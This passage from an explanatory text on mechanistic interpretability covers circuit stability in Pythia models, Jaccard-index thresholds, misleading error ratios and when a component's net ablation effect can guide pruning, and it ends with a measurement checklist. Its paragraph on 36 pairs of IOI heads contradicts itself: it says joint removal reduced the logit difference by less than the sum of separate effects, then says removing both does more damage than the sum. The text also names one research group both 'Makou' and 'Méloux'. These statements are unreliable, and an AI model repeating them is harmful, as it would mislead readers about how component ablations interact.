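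Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different edges, but each worked about as well on the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check their tests, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

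Mahale compared circuits from different methods and metrics and found almost no agreement in what they did, whereas Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed. Changing the examples may therefore select different edges from the same mechanism, while changing the metric may select another part of the model, but one study of each kind isn't enough to be sure.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average of 0.56 is below that threshold. But the index weights all edges equally, so a circuit could fall short only because its least important edges vary.

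A claim about one named path is less prone to these problems because it requires no search or threshold. The researcher can patch that path exactly and see how often the sign of its effect changes across prompts. The choice of prompts, reference and metric still matters just as much.

Ratios can exaggerate the spread. Wu and colleagues found a prompt on which a circuit's error was 0.267 with 31 edges and about 80 with more edges. The error is divided by the full model's response, which was close to zero on such prompts, so a modest gap looked very large. Also reporting the gap in logits avoids this problem.

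### When the net effect is enough

Deciding whether to remove a component doesn't require tracing paths, because its net effect already includes every path and any compensation by later components. Mueller (2024), who argues for studying local connections, accepts that people who edit or prune models may need to find only the components that change the output. Measuring the net effect of head 10.7 takes one patched run per pair of prompts, whereas measuring its effects along 52 paths would take many more.

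A component's measured effect can guide a decision to remove it if the experiment matches the planned removal. The researcher has to use prompts like those the model will receive, and a metric that covers everything the model should still do well. Someone who tested head 10.7 only on IOI would delete it and make the model worse on ordinary text. The experiment should also replace the head's output with what deletion will leave in its place, which is zero unless the developer adds the head's average output back in. If the developer trains the model again afterwards, the weights change and the measurement no longer applies.

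A claim about a component's net effect must also match the background in which the effect was measured, meaning which other components were intact. We can't infer the effect of removing several components together from net effects measured one at a time. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of IOI heads, each with one S-inhibition head and one head that helps to detect the repeated name. Removing both heads always reduced the logit difference by less than the sum of their separate effects, with a gap of up to 0.5. Other components overlap in function, so removing both does more damage than the sum. Anyone who plans to delete a group should therefore measure the effect of ablating the whole group at once.

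The net effect isn't enough for someone who wants to repair a component, explain how it works or predict what it will do after other parts change. It may not even show where to edit the model. Mueller cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that the places causal tests identify are not reliably the best places to change a model's weights.

### A checklist

1. Decide what the claim is for: deleting a component, cutting an edge, steering, or explaining the model.
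2. Name the model version, the component and the paths. Say which later components recompute.
3. Give the prompts, the reference, and the direction of the change.
4. Choose a signed metric, and check the right and wrong answers separately.
5. Patch in both directions. If other components will be missing, measure the effect without them.
6. Report the average effect, its spread, and how often the sign changes.
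7. Repeat the measurement on new samples and different wordings.
8. For a circuit, list the harmful components, test the selected edges alone, and try other reasonable settings.
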